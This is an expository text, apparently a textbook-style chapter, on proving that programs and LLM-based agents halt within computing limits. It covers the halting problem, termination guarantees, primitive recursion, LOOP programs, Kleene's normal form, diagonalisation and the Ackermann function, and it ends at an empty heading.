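# Guaranteeing that learned systems halt and stay within a computing limit

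## Saying what has to halt

A program halts, or terminates, when it reaches a final state after finitely many steps. An addition routine halts almost at once, while a program with a faulty loop may never stop by itself. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual consequences of failing to halt as exhausted resources, unresponsive systems and severe failures in real deployments. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have asked which programs halt and how anyone could know beforehand.

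The question of whether a program halts arises again with learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour depends partly on numbers adjusted by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Nobody fixes the length of a language model's answer in advance. An agent built on such a model may call it five times or five hundred times for a single task. Whoever runs the system pays for every step and may have to promise a customer or a regulator that it will stop by a certain time.

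A guarantee that a system will halt has to specify what halts. A web server should run for months, but each request to it should finish within seconds. For a learned system, the natural unit is also a single task, meaning one question and its answer.

### Programs, steps and functions

A program is a finite list of exact instructions, and its input is the data it starts with. The standard formal model of computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a finite number of states, a tape of cells that is as long as the work requires, and a table. For each state and each symbol under the reading head, the table gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head. The machine takes one step each time it applies the table.

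Engineers count computation in units such as machine instructions, network layers or tokens of text. The choice of unit changes the figures, and it can hide the condition that the work within each unit must also finish. For example, a limit of 1,000 tokens does not bound the total computation if computing a single token can go on forever.

A program computes a function from inputs to outputs. For example, a program that repeatedly halves a whole number until the result is odd turns 12 into 6, then 3, and stops. It never stops on 0, because half of 0 is 0, so the function it computes has no value at 0 and is called a partial function. A total function has a value for every input, so a program that computes one always halts. Adding a line that stops this program when the input is 0 would make it halt on every input.

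Most accidental endless loops are about this easy to repair, but some are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a machine that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. The machine is simple to build, but for more than three centuries no mathematician could tell whether it would halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

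### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finitely many steps, whether the program halts on that input. No such procedure exists.

Suppose a program, called the tester, could always determine correctly whether any given program halts on a given input. Programs are text, so a program can take any program as input, including itself. We can then write a program Q that takes a program P as input and uses the tester to check whether P halts when given its own text. If the tester outputs "halts", Q loops forever, and if it outputs "does not halt", Q stops. When Q is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester is wrong in either case, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

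Textbooks usually credit this argument to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing's machines print the digits of a number without end, and he proved instead that it is undecidable whether a given machine keeps printing digits forever. The familiar argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, since the result follows easily from the methods he developed.

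The theorem rules out a single tester for all programs. It does not rule out a proof that one particular program halts, a tester for a restricted class of programs, or a tester that sometimes answers "unknown". CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure settles every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write programs in a form that is easy to check. For instance, if every loop has a number of rounds fixed before it starts, the program always halts (the next section covers this restriction, called primitive recursion).

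Still, a question that the theorem leaves open can be very hard to answer. One short program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The program has halted on every number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it halts on all of them.

More trials would not help much. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for computer code, points out that no finite run can show that a program never ends, and no feasible list of runs can show that it ends on every input. A run that stops proves that the program halts on that input, but a run still going after a week proves only that the program did not halt within a week.

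The theorem still allows practical tools that work on some programs. Sultan and colleagues took 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools and had language models judge whether each halts on every input. They ran GPT-5 twenty times per program, drew ten of the twenty answers at random and counted any disagreement among those ten as "unknown". Scored this way, GPT-5 would have placed second among the specialised tools, although its training data may have included some of the programs, which the competition publishes. But when GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run for ever, only 41% of its answers came with a proof, in the form of a description of an endless run that a checking tool accepted. The competition awards 2 points for a correct verdict of "halts" and deducts 32 for a wrong one. Anyone who must sign a guarantee has reason to weigh errors in much the same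 way, and to want a proof as well as a verdict.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If a machine with finite memory uses no randomness or outside input, it will repeat itself forever once it returns to an earlier configuration. In principle, a tester could therefore determine whether it halts by running it for as many steps as it has configurations. But this is impractical even for a machine with a million two-state parts, which has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits.

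### Four strengths of guarantee

"It will stop" can mean at least four things, and each of the meanings below implies the ones before it.

The weakest guarantee is almost-sure termination, which means the program halts with probability 1. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, give the standard example of a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. An endless run of tails is possible but has probability zero. No fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough, because the program has a 1/2^k chance of still running after k tosses.

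*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) defines a program's expected running time as the probability that it runs for more than 0 steps, plus the probability that it runs for more than 1 step, and so on. For the coin program, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which comes to 2 tosses. A program can halt with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected running time. One example is a random walk that starts one step from home, moves one step left or right with equal probability, and halts when it gets home. The probability that it is still running after k steps shrinks only about as fast as 1/√k, so the sum grows without limit.

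Anyone told that a program "halts with probability 1" should therefore also ask about its mean running time. If outside parties make choices during the run, the mean can be finite for every possible set of choices and still have no single upper bound that holds for all of them, as in a program constructed by Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana. Halting with probability 1, or almost-sure termination, is also harder to check than ordinary halting. Kaminski and Katoen's results imply that even a tester with correct answers to every ordinary halting question could not decide it for all programs that toss coins.

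A stronger guarantee is that the program halts on every possible run, even those with probability zero. For example, a program that asks a user for a whole number and counts down from it to 0 will halt if the user enters one. But nobody can set a limit on the number of steps at the start, because the user may enter a number of any size.

A step bound computable from the input is stronger still. A program that searches an unsorted list of n names for a particular name makes at most n comparisons, so anyone who knows the list's length knows the limit before the search begins.

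For a program that receives all its data at the start and uses no randomness, always halting is equivalent in theory to having a computable bound on the number of steps. If the program halts on every input, running it and counting its steps computes such a bound. This bound is useless as a guarantee, because it is available only after the program has finished. A useful bound must take far less computation to work out than running the program does.

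The equivalence still holds if the program tosses coins, as long as each choice has finitely many alternatives. If every possible run from a given input ends, then there are only finitely many runs, and the longest of them sets the bound. So if such a program has no step bound on some input, it must have at least one endless run on that input, however improbable. This does not apply to the countdown program, because its user chooses among infinitely many numbers.

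The strongest guarantee is a fixed limit on the number of steps, the same for every input. For example, a program that checks only the first hundred characters of a text for a question mark makes at most a hundred comparisons, however long the text is. This form is the most convenient for someone who must set a deadline or a price in advance. It is also the most restrictive, because a program with a fixed limit cannot read all of a sufficiently long input.

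### A language model and its end token

A neural network is a program made of layers that do arithmetic on lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass.

A language model is a network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A forward pass takes the text so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An ordinary program around the network then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. This repetition is called the generation loop. It stops when the program picks the end token, a special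 token that marks the end of the text.

The loop is a few lines of conventional code, and any programmer can read it to see where the system could stop. But the condition for leaving the loop depends on the weights, which may number in the billions, and sometimes on random draws, so reading the code is not enough to tell whether the system will stop.

### Four loops in one agent

Suppose a user asks an agent which opened first, the Suez Canal or the Brooklyn Bridge. The agent consists of a language model, a search tool and a program that connects them. The model first outputs a search request. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. If the results cover only the canal, the model may output a second search request. When the model outputs an answer with no request in it, the program passes the answer to the user and stops.

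These systems repeat computation in four places. The innermost repetition is from layer to layer within one forward pass. The designers fixed the number of layers when they built the network, and the input doesn't change it.

Some networks also iterate internally, although many language models do not. A block of layers runs repeatedly until a computed condition holds, for instance until the numbers stop changing or a learned signal passes a threshold. The number of rounds in a single forward pass can therefore depend on the input.

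The generation loop runs the forward pass once per token until the end token appears. The agent loop runs around the generation loop. In each iteration, the model acts, receives a result and is ready for the next call. The number of agent loop iterations depends on the model's text and on what the search tool returns, which is outside the system.

A guarantee for the whole agent needs a guarantee for each of these loops. If every loop has a fixed limit, the limits multiply. Suppose the network has a block of 40 layers that runs at most 5 times in a forward pass, each text has at most 1,000 tokens, and the agent loop allows at most 8 calls. Then the agent performs at most 40 × 5 × 1,000 × 8 = 1.6 million layer evaluations. The arithmetic inside a layer can grow with the length of the text, so a bound in seconds also needs a limit on that length. Without the limit on tokens, the total has no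 bound, however strict the other limits are. If the generation loop is then guaranteed only to halt with probability 1, the agent also halts with probability 1, but there is no fixed time by which it must answer.

Guarantees for the inner loops also do not extend to the outer one. An agent can send the same fruitless query forever, even if every text it generates ends properly and every search returns. An engineer can stop such a loop with a step budget, a counter outside the model that ends the run after a set number of steps.

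The search tool is also a program and needs its own guarantee, because the agent would stall if the tool never replied, just as it would if it generated text endlessly. A tool that let the agent write and run its own programs would bring back the full halting problem, because those programs could be arbitrary. CSER observes that designers need not build a system that can run arbitrary programs.

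## Restricting a program's form so that it must halt

No procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, but a designer can choose a language in which every program halts. Logicians described such a language before computers existed. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem showed how to build much of arithmetic from step-by-step definitions that always produce a value, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel stated the rules exactly to prove his incompleteness theorems. Mathematicians now call the functions these rules produce primitive recursive.

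A primitive recursive function takes whole numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) and returns a whole number. These numbers can represent any text or picture, because a computer stores both as strings of binary digits, and each string can be read as a number.

### The basic functions and the two rules

The three basic functions are simple. The zero function returns 0. The successor function s adds one, so s(4) = 5. A projection returns one of its inputs unchanged, so the second projection of (7, 4, 9) is 4.

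The first rule, composition, uses the outputs of some functions as the inputs to another. Composing s with itself gives s(s(x)), which is x + 2.

The second rule, primitive recursion, makes a new function h out of two functions f and g that are already available:

```
h(x, 0)     = f(x)
h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y))
```

The first line gives the starting value, and the second gives each further value from the one before it. To find h(x, 3), one works out f(x) and then applies g three times. The input y sets the number of rounds, so anyone can read that number off before the first round begins. (The letter x may stand for several inputs, or for none.)

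Addition is the simplest example. Here f returns x, and g applies s to the previous value:

```
x + 0       = x
x + (y + 1) = s(x + y)
```

So 2 + 3 = s(2 + 2) = s(s(2 + 1)) = s(s(s(2 + 0))) = s(s(s(2))) = 5. Multiplication then uses addition in its second line:

```
x · 0       = 0
x · (y + 1) = (x · y) + x
```

So 2 · 3 = (2 · 2) + 2 = ((2 · 1) + 2) + 2 = (((2 · 0) + 2) + 2) + 2 = 6. Repeated multiplication gives powers in the same way.

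Every function built by these rules is total. The basic functions have a value for every input, and composing total functions gives a total function. In primitive recursion, h(x, 0) has a value because f(x) has one. Each later value exists because g computes it from the previous one, and the calculation reaches h(x, y) after y rounds.

The rules also yield most of what a programmer expects. In *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, matklad builds a small toolkit from them. Subtraction repeatedly takes away 1 and stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Then 1 − x is 1 when x is 0 and 0 otherwise, so it tests for zero. If c is the result of a test, either 1 or 0, then c · a + (1 − c) · b equals a when the test succeeds and b when it fails, so it works as an if-statement.

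Searching is also possible if a limit is worked out beforehand. A bounded search tries 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the limit, and returns the first number that meets a condition, or the limit plus one if none does. For example, Euclid proved that there is always a prime number above x and no larger than x! + 1, where x! is 1 · 2 · … · x. A search for the next prime after x can therefore stop at x! + 1 and will always find one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), almost every function on whole numbers that comes up in ordinary mathematics is primitive recursive.

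### The LOOP language

Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, defined a programming language, LOOP, whose programs compute the same functions. A LOOP program works on registers that each hold a whole number of any size, and it has only five kinds of instruction. `X = Y` copies a number, `X = X + 1` adds one and `X = 0` clears a register. `LOOP X` and `END` enclose a block of instructions, which runs as many times as the number in X.

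The machine reads that number once, when it arrives at the loop. The following program shows why this matters:

```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 3, the machine runs the middle line three times and X ends at 6, so the program doubles its input. If the machine instead reread X before each round, the loop would never end, because X would grow as fast as the number of rounds.

Subtraction takes two loops, one inside the other:

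```
LOOP Y
  A = 0
  LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
  END
END
```

If X holds 3, the inner loop runs three times and sets X to 0, then 1, then 2, lowering X by one overall. If X holds 0, the inner loop does not run and X stays at 0. The outer loop repeats this Y times, which subtracts Y from X without going below 0.

Any primitive recursion translates into a loop. The program puts f(x) into a register R and 0 into a counter I, then Y times replaces R by g(x, I, R) and adds one to I. LOOP programs can also be translated into primitive recursions, so they compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, as Meyer and Ritchie proved.

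### Why every LOOP program halts

Every LOOP program halts, whatever numbers its registers hold at the start. The proof is by induction on the text of the program, which means proving the claim for the smallest programs and then for each way of building a larger program from smaller ones.

The smallest programs are single assignments, and each of them finishes in one step.

If P and Q both halt from any starting numbers, then so does the program that runs P followed by Q. P halts, and Q then halts from whatever numbers P leaves in the registers.

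The remaining case is a loop around P, where P halts from any starting numbers. When the machine reaches `LOOP X`, register X holds some number n, and the machine runs P exactly n times, even if P changes X. Every run halts, because P halts from whatever numbers the registers hold when it starts. The language has no other way to build a program, so the proof is complete.

Meyer and Ritchie reach the same conclusion by counting steps. They add `T = T + 1` after each assignment in any LOOP program, where T is a register the program does not otherwise use. The result is another LOOP program, and T ends up holding the number of assignments the original program carries out. The running time of a LOOP program is therefore a primitive recursive function, though computing it this way takes as long as running the program.

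They also showed how to bound a program's running time from its text. If the program has k instructions and its loops are nested n deep, its running time never exceeds the result of applying a fixed function for depth n to the largest input k times in a row. The function is doubling for depth 1, 2^x for depth 2, and for depth 3 a tower of powers 2^(2^(2^…)) that is x twos high.

The doubling program has three instructions and one loop. Its bound is 8x, but it makes x assignments. The subtraction program has seven instructions and two nested loops. With 3 in both registers, it makes 15 assignments. Its bound is calculated by raising 2 to the power of 3, then raising 2 to the power of the result, for seven rounds in total. After three rounds the value is 2^256, which has 78 digits.

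A cleverer analysis can often find a tighter bound, but no method can always do so. For programs with loops nested three or more deep, Meyer and Ritchie proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program stays within the bounds for a shallower nesting. A LOOP program's form therefore guarantees that it halts but only partly determines how long it runs. They add that a program whose running time had no bound smaller than the function for depth 7 might as well contain an endless loop, because on inputs larger than two it would outlast the Milky Way. Anyone who relies on a halting guarantee of this kind should also ask for the bound and check that it is small enough for their purpose.

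### Searching without a limit

The mu-operator, written μ, is a search with no limit. The expression μy R(x, y) stands for the smallest y that meets the condition R for the given x. To find it, a program tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the condition holds.

A program can search for the square root of x by trying y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until y · y = x. If x is 9, it stops at 3. If x is 10, no whole number works, since 3 · 3 is too small and 4 · 4 is too large. The program has no instruction to stop once y · y exceeds x, so it never halts, and the function it computes has no value at 10.

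This search is easy to repair. No square root of x is larger than x, so a search bounded at x finds the root if there is one and reports failure otherwise. The repair relies on a known limit for square roots, and other conditions may have no known limit that is suitable.

An unbounded search can also get stuck partway. If testing the condition never finishes for y = 2, the search never reaches y = 3, even if 3 would have met the condition. The definition of μy therefore requires the test to finish for every number below the answer.

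Adding the mu-operator to the rules of primitive recursion gives the partial recursive functions. These are exactly the functions that Turing machines can compute and so, as far as anyone knows, all the functions that any computer can compute. The equivalent in a programming language is adding a `while` loop, which repeats as long as a condition holds.

### Kleene's normal form theorem

A program may contain many unbounded searches, some inside others. Stephen Kleene showed that one is always enough. In the version that textbooks now give, the normal form theorem of Kleene (1936), in *General recursive functions of natural numbers*, provides two fixed primitive recursive parts, T and U. For every computable function f there is a number e such that, for every input x,

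f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)).

The equals sign means that both sides have the same value, or that neither has one. The number e is a code for a program that computes f. T tests whether y is the code of a run of program e on input x, from its start to a final state. U extracts the output from the code of such a run. The right-hand side therefore goes through all numbers until one of them codes such a run, then returns that run's output. T and U are the same for every function with one input, and only e changes.

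The proof has to show that a whole run fits into one number and that checking the number needs no unbounded search. We can encode a list of numbers as a single number by using its entries as powers of successive primes. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 becomes 2^4 · 3^2 · 5^5 · 7^2 · 11^6, with one added to each entry so that zeros at the end of a list still count. Every number breaks down into primes in only one way, so we can recover the list exactly.

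The program from the previous section that halves a number until the result is odd makes a convenient example, because its whole situation at any moment is one number. Its run on 12 is the list 12, 6, 3, and the code of that list is

2^13 · 3^7 · 5^4 = 11,197,440,000.

Given this number as y, the test T unpacks the list and checks that it begins with the input, 12. It then checks that every entry except the last is even and is followed by half its value, and that the last entry is odd. The list passes these checks, so T outputs yes and U returns the last entry, 3. For the input 0, the program produces 0, 0, 0 and so on, never reaching an odd number. T therefore outputs no for every y, and the search runs forever, as the program does.

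For a general program, T decodes e into a list of instructions and then checks each step of the supposed run against them. A list coded by y has fewer than y entries, and each entry is smaller than y. All the decoding and checking can therefore use loops whose number of rounds is fixed in advance from y and e, so T and U always halt, even when y is nonsense. The Open Logic Project's *The Normal Form Theorem* notes that each computable function has infinitely many possible codes e, because infinitely many programs compute it.

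The full proof is long because it has to spell out the coding in detail, but *Theory Standard_Results*, a file of proofs for the proof-checking program Isabelle, contains a machine-checked version. The file includes a function that counts the mu-operators in a definition and a proof that one is always enough.

### One place where a program can fail to halt

This search is impractical. On the input 12, it rejects more than eleven billion numbers before it finds a run with two halvings. But ordinary programs can have the same structure without the waste. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, keeps a record of the current state, applies one step of the program to it, and repeats until the state is final. Each step always halts, and the repetition is the only unbounded loop.

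Meyer and Ritchie describe a rewriting that produces this shape directly. They give each instruction of the old program a flag, which is a register that is either on or off, and replace the instruction with a block that does nothing unless the flag is on. When it is on, the block carries out the instruction and switches on the flag of whichever instruction comes next. The blocks run in sequence inside one outer loop. The flags keep track of the position in the old program, and only the outer loop repeats, however many loops the old program had and however deeply they were nested.

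Any computation can therefore be rewritten so that only one known loop, the outer one, might run forever. The form of the rest guarantees that it halts, so a reviewer can spend all their effort on that loop. A language model's generation loop has this shape, with the forward pass as the step, and a later section discusses it. Rewriting a program this way does not make the outer loop halt. Deciding whether it halts means deciding whether there is a y for which T is true, which in general is as hard as the halting problem.

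The theorem also explains why a finished run proves that a program halts, but an unfinished run doesn't by itself prove that it never will. If program e halts on x, there is a number y that proves it, and anyone can use T to check y in a predictable amount of time. If e does not halt on x, no such number exists, and proving that it never halts requires another method.

### When someone knows a bound

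If a program computes f in at most b(x) steps on every input x, and b is primitive recursive, then f is also primitive recursive and can be computed without unbounded search.

matklad gives a proof that is close to working code. A Turing machine's tape splits into two parts, to the left and to the right of the reading head. If the tape holds only zeros and ones, each part is a number in binary notation. Together with the machine's state this makes three numbers, which one can pack into a single number as 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. Reading a symbol, writing a symbol and moving the head become division, remainder and multiplication by 2. One step of the machine is then a primitive recursive function of the packed number. Let this function leave a final state unchanged. A LOOP program can work out b(x), apply the step function that many times and read off the output. Since the original machine has halted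 by then, the output is f(x).

In the normal form, the same change replaces μy with a bounded search. A machine that takes at most b(x) steps can add at most b(x) cells to its tape, which limits the size of every state in its run. The code of the whole run is therefore smaller than a limit computable from x and b(x), and the search for y can stop at that limit.

Primitive recursive time bounds can be extremely large. One example, from matklad, is 2^(2^N) steps for an input of length N, which has 309 digits when N = 10. Any program that finishes within that bound has an equivalent that uses only bounded loops, and hardly any practical program takes longer. The running time of every LOOP program is also primitive recursive, so a function is primitive recursive exactly when some program computes it within a primitive recursive number of steps. A program that always halts but computes a function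 that is not primitive recursive, such as the Ackermann function of the next section, must exceed every such bound on some inputs.

The argument requires b to be a bound, and rewriting the program does not help prove that it is. If b is too small for some input, the bounded program still halts on schedule, but the simulated machine has not reached a final state, so there is no answer to read. The new program then computes a different function from the old one. This may be acceptable, but guaranteeing both an answer and a deadline requires proving that b is large enough.

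matklad wrote the article against a common belief about configuration languages, which programmers use to describe the settings of other software. Designers of such languages often advertise that theirs cannot express every computable function, as though this kept programs under control. But a program that needs a billion years is no better for its user than one that never stops, and LOOP-style languages allow both quick programs and hopeless ones. The objection is fair as far as waiting time goes. A language with bounded loops still gives its users a proof of halting without any work on their part, and for some purposes, such as defining a function that must have a value everywhere, that is what they need.

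### Unbounded searches that always end

A program with an unbounded search can still halt on every input. For example, a program can look for the next prime after x by trying x + 1, x + 2 and so on, with no limit written into the code. It always halts because, as Euclid proved, there is always another prime. That proof comes from number theory and can't be derived from the form of the loop alone.

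Even addition has a normal form that uses a mu-operator. The operator searches for a finished run of a program that adds two numbers, and the search succeeds for every pair of inputs because the program always finishes. The same function can therefore have one program whose form guarantees that it halts and another that also always halts but needs a separate argument to show it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "recursive functions" only for partial recursive functions that have a value for every input. Each has a definition in which every search ends. Some are not primitive recursive, so computing them requires an unbounded search, though that search always succeeds. A rule that rejected every program with an unbounded loop would exclude these functions entirely, along with many harmless programs that could be rewritten with bounded loops. Rejection would show only that a program's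 form does not prove that it halts.

### Why banning "while" is not enough

A language whose programs must halt has to restrict `goto` as well as `while`, because a `goto` that sends the machine back to an earlier line creates a loop. *A Programming Formalism for PR* (Tourlakis, 2018) describes LOOP as lacking an unrestricted do-while instruction or, equivalently, a goto instruction.

Functions that call themselves have the same effect. This definition in the language Python contains no loop at all:

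```
def f(n):
    return f(n + 1)
```

To compute f(0), the machine must first compute f(1), which requires f(2), and so on without end. (In practice, Python stops with an error when too many calls are waiting, but that is a limit of the implementation.) Primitive recursion lets a function refer to itself in only one way, by using its value at y to compute its value at y + 1. The references therefore go down until they reach 0. General recursion has no such rule. It allows the halving-and-tripling program from the previous section to be written as a short function, and nobody knows whether that program halts on every positive number.

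Banning functions that mention their own names does not guarantee that a program halts if functions can take other functions as inputs. Suppose w applies any function it is given to itself, so that w(f) = f(f). Evaluating w(w) then gives w(w) again, so the evaluation never ends, even though w doesn't mention its own name and contains no loop. By extending this technique slightly, programmers can reproduce any recursive definition, and therefore any `while` loop. The language that matklad constructs avoids this because every function in it takes numbers and returns a number, so no function can receive itself.

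A `for` loop does not always halt, although it usually goes through a fixed collection. In Python, a `for` loop that goes through a list and adds an item to it in each round will run until memory is full. The doubling program halts because the machine fixes the number of rounds on entering the loop, and this loop breaks that condition.

Someone who reviews a restricted language therefore has to check whether the induction proof still works for each construct. An if-statement passes because it halts if both branches halt. An instruction to leave a loop early also passes, since it can only reduce the number of rounds. Function calls pass if each function calls only functions defined before it, which rules out circular calls. (Total programming languages, covered in the next section, also allow some recursion but check that it makes progress.) Calls to outside software and instructions that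 run any text as a program need the same care as an agent's tools, since a single unrestricted one is enough to undo the restrictions on everything else.

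## Weighing what a restricted form cannot compute

Every LOOP program halts, but LOOP cannot express every total function. Several designers have added constructs that let it express more functions while keeping the guarantee. No language that guarantees halting can express all the total computable functions, because anyone can use the language's definition to construct one that it lacks.

### The diagonal argument

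Take a language in which every program halts, and suppose a computer can check whether a given text is a valid program. The computer can then list all the programs that take one number and return one number. It goes through all possible texts, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and keeps the valid ones. Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on be the functions these programs compute, and define a new function:

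g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

If the list began with the four functions below, g would add one to each number on the diagonal, which gives 1, 3, 5 and 10.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(x) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁(x) = x + 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| f₂(x) = 2x | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| f₃(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | **9** |

The function g is total and computable. To compute g(n), a program finds the nth program on the list, runs it on n, and adds one to the result. This run always finishes. But g is not on the list, because if it were fₖ for some k, then fₖ(k) would equal fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

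Adding g to the language as a new instruction makes g computable, but the larger language has its own list, and the same construction produces a function missing from that list.

The argument does not work against general languages. *System PCF of Recursive Functions*, a chapter of Robert Harper's programming languages textbook, works through the argument for PCF, a small language with unrestricted recursion. A PCF program for g does exist and has some number k on the list. When it runs on k, it has to run itself on k first, so it never finishes. Neither side of the equation has a value, so there is no contradiction.

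No computer can list exactly those programs in a general language that always halt, because the diagonal argument would apply to the list. Any rule that a computer can check will therefore exclude some programs that always halt or admit some that don't. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) describes this as a choice between security and universality. He notes that early computer scientists chose universality and suggests that it may be time to reconsider.

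### Interpreters

An interpreter for the language is a program u that takes a program's number and an input and returns the result, so u(n, x) = fₙ(x). If u could be written in the language, g could be too, because g(n) = u(n, n) + 1. An always-halting language therefore cannot normally express its own interpreter. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, point out that the proof also applies to any class of total functions that allows steps like adding one.

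Turner thinks programmers could accept this limit. A slightly stronger always-halting language can express the first language's interpreter, a stronger one still can express the second's, and so on. An always-halting language can also express its own compiler, because a compiler translates programs without running them.

A LOOP program can also interpret any program for b steps, where b is an extra input, by the method of the previous section. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown built such an interpreter for System T, an always-halting language that Kurt Gödel studied. The interpreter is itself written in System T, and it simplifies System T programs using a limited supply of "fuel".

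Some always-halting languages do have self-interpreters of a sort. *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) constructs one for a language called F-omega. F-omega gives every expression a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and a checker rejects programs whose types do not fit. The code of a program also has a type, which depends on the type of the program it represents. The diagonal argument uses the same x as both a function's code and that function's input. F-omega's checker does not have to accept this double use, so the argument does not rule out a self-interpreter for F-omega.

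How much this achieves depends on the definition of an interpreter. Under Brown and Palsberg's definition, an interpreter takes a coded program and returns the program itself. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that almost any always-halting language with numbers and pairs has such a self-interpreter. He says that his construction abuses the definition and that the field needs a better one. Ding and Zhang considered interpreters closer to those programmers use, which accept any program text and report an error if the types do not fit. All codes then have the same type, so the checker no longer blocks the double use of x, and such an interpreter for F-omega is impossible. A designer who wants to run source text inside the language should assume that the limit applies.

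### The Ackermann function

The function g depends on how someone happens to list the programs, so it isn't very informative in itself. In the 1920s David Hilbert conjectured that every computable function was primitive recursive, and two of his students, Gabriel Sudan and Wilhelm Ackermann, found counterexamples with simple definitions. Rózsa Péter and Raphael Robinson later simplified Ackermann's to the version below:

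```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

The calculation always ends because each call on the right-hand side has either a smaller first input, or the same first input and a smaller second one. The second input can become huge when the first falls, but the first can fall only a finite number of times, and between falls the second decreases with each call.

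For example, A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2, so A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, 2) = 3. Continuing in this way gives a simple formula for each of the first rows:

| Row | Formula | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(0, n) | n + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A(1, n) | n + 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A(2, n) | 2n + 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| A(3, n) | 2^(n + 3) − 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 |

Row 4 starts with A(4, 0) = A(3, 1) = 13. Next, A(4, 1) = A(3, 13) = 2^16 − 3 = 65,533. Then A(4, 2) = A(3, 65,533) = 2^65,536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits.

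Each row of the Ackermann function is built by repeatedly applying the previous row. To get A(m + 1, n), one starts with 1 and applies row m to it n + 1 times. A LOOP program also gets its growth from repetition, but its text contains a fixed number of loops, so the Ackermann function outgrows every primitive recursive function.

The proof shows that every primitive recursive function stays below some row m on all inputs. If the function has several inputs, its value is compared with the row's value at the largest one. The function that adds one stays below row 1, which adds two. Composing two functions, or repeating a function in a loop, can require a higher row, but only by a limited number of rows each time. A definition uses these rules finitely many times, so some row is high enough.

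Suppose A were primitive recursive. Then A(n, n) would be too, and some row m would stay above it, so A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n to m gives A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible. Each row is primitive recursive, but the number of nested loops needed to compute row m grows with m, so no single primitive recursive program can compute every row.

### Halting too late to matter

None of the three equations increases a number by more than one, so a program that follows them to compute A(4, 2) needs at least about 2^65,536 steps, which is more than 10^19,000. A computer that had taken 10^18 steps a second since the universe began would have taken fewer than 10^36.

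A language that cannot express the Ackermann function still has this problem. Row 4 by itself is primitive recursive, so a LOOP program can compute it, and the program's form proves that it halts. But LOOP also builds numbers by adding one at a time, so on input 2 the program would run just as hopelessly long.

A better program can sometimes help. A laptop can print all the digits of 2^65,536 − 3 almost at once if its programmer knows the formula. But no formula would be enough to print A(4, 3), because it has more than 10^19,000 digits and printing each one takes at least one step.

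### Blum's size theorem

A restricted language can also make programs much longer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that this increase has no computable limit. For any computable factor, such as 2^(2^s) for a general program of size s, every always-halting language for functions on whole numbers can express some function whose shortest program in that language is larger than its shortest general program by at least that factor.

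Every LOOP program halts, and only finitely many have at most B characters. A program in a general language can therefore run all of them on a number x, return one more than the largest output, and always halt. No LOOP program of at most B characters computes the same function, because the general program's output is always larger. A longer LOOP program can compute it by containing all the short programs one after another and comparing their outputs.

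The general program needs only a LOOP interpreter and the number B, which can be written compactly. If B is 2^(2^5,000) and the whole program takes 5,000 characters, the shortest LOOP program for the same function has more than B characters.

Harper explains that a program in an always-halting language has to contain the proof that it halts, while in a general language the programmer can leave that proof outside the code. If the designer fixes in advance which kinds of proof count, some programs will need very long proofs.

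This example is contrived, and nobody could run the general program either. In a 2014 blog post, *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*, Harper concedes that the theorem shows only that a bad case exists, so one can argue that such a case will never come up in practice.

### Total functional programming

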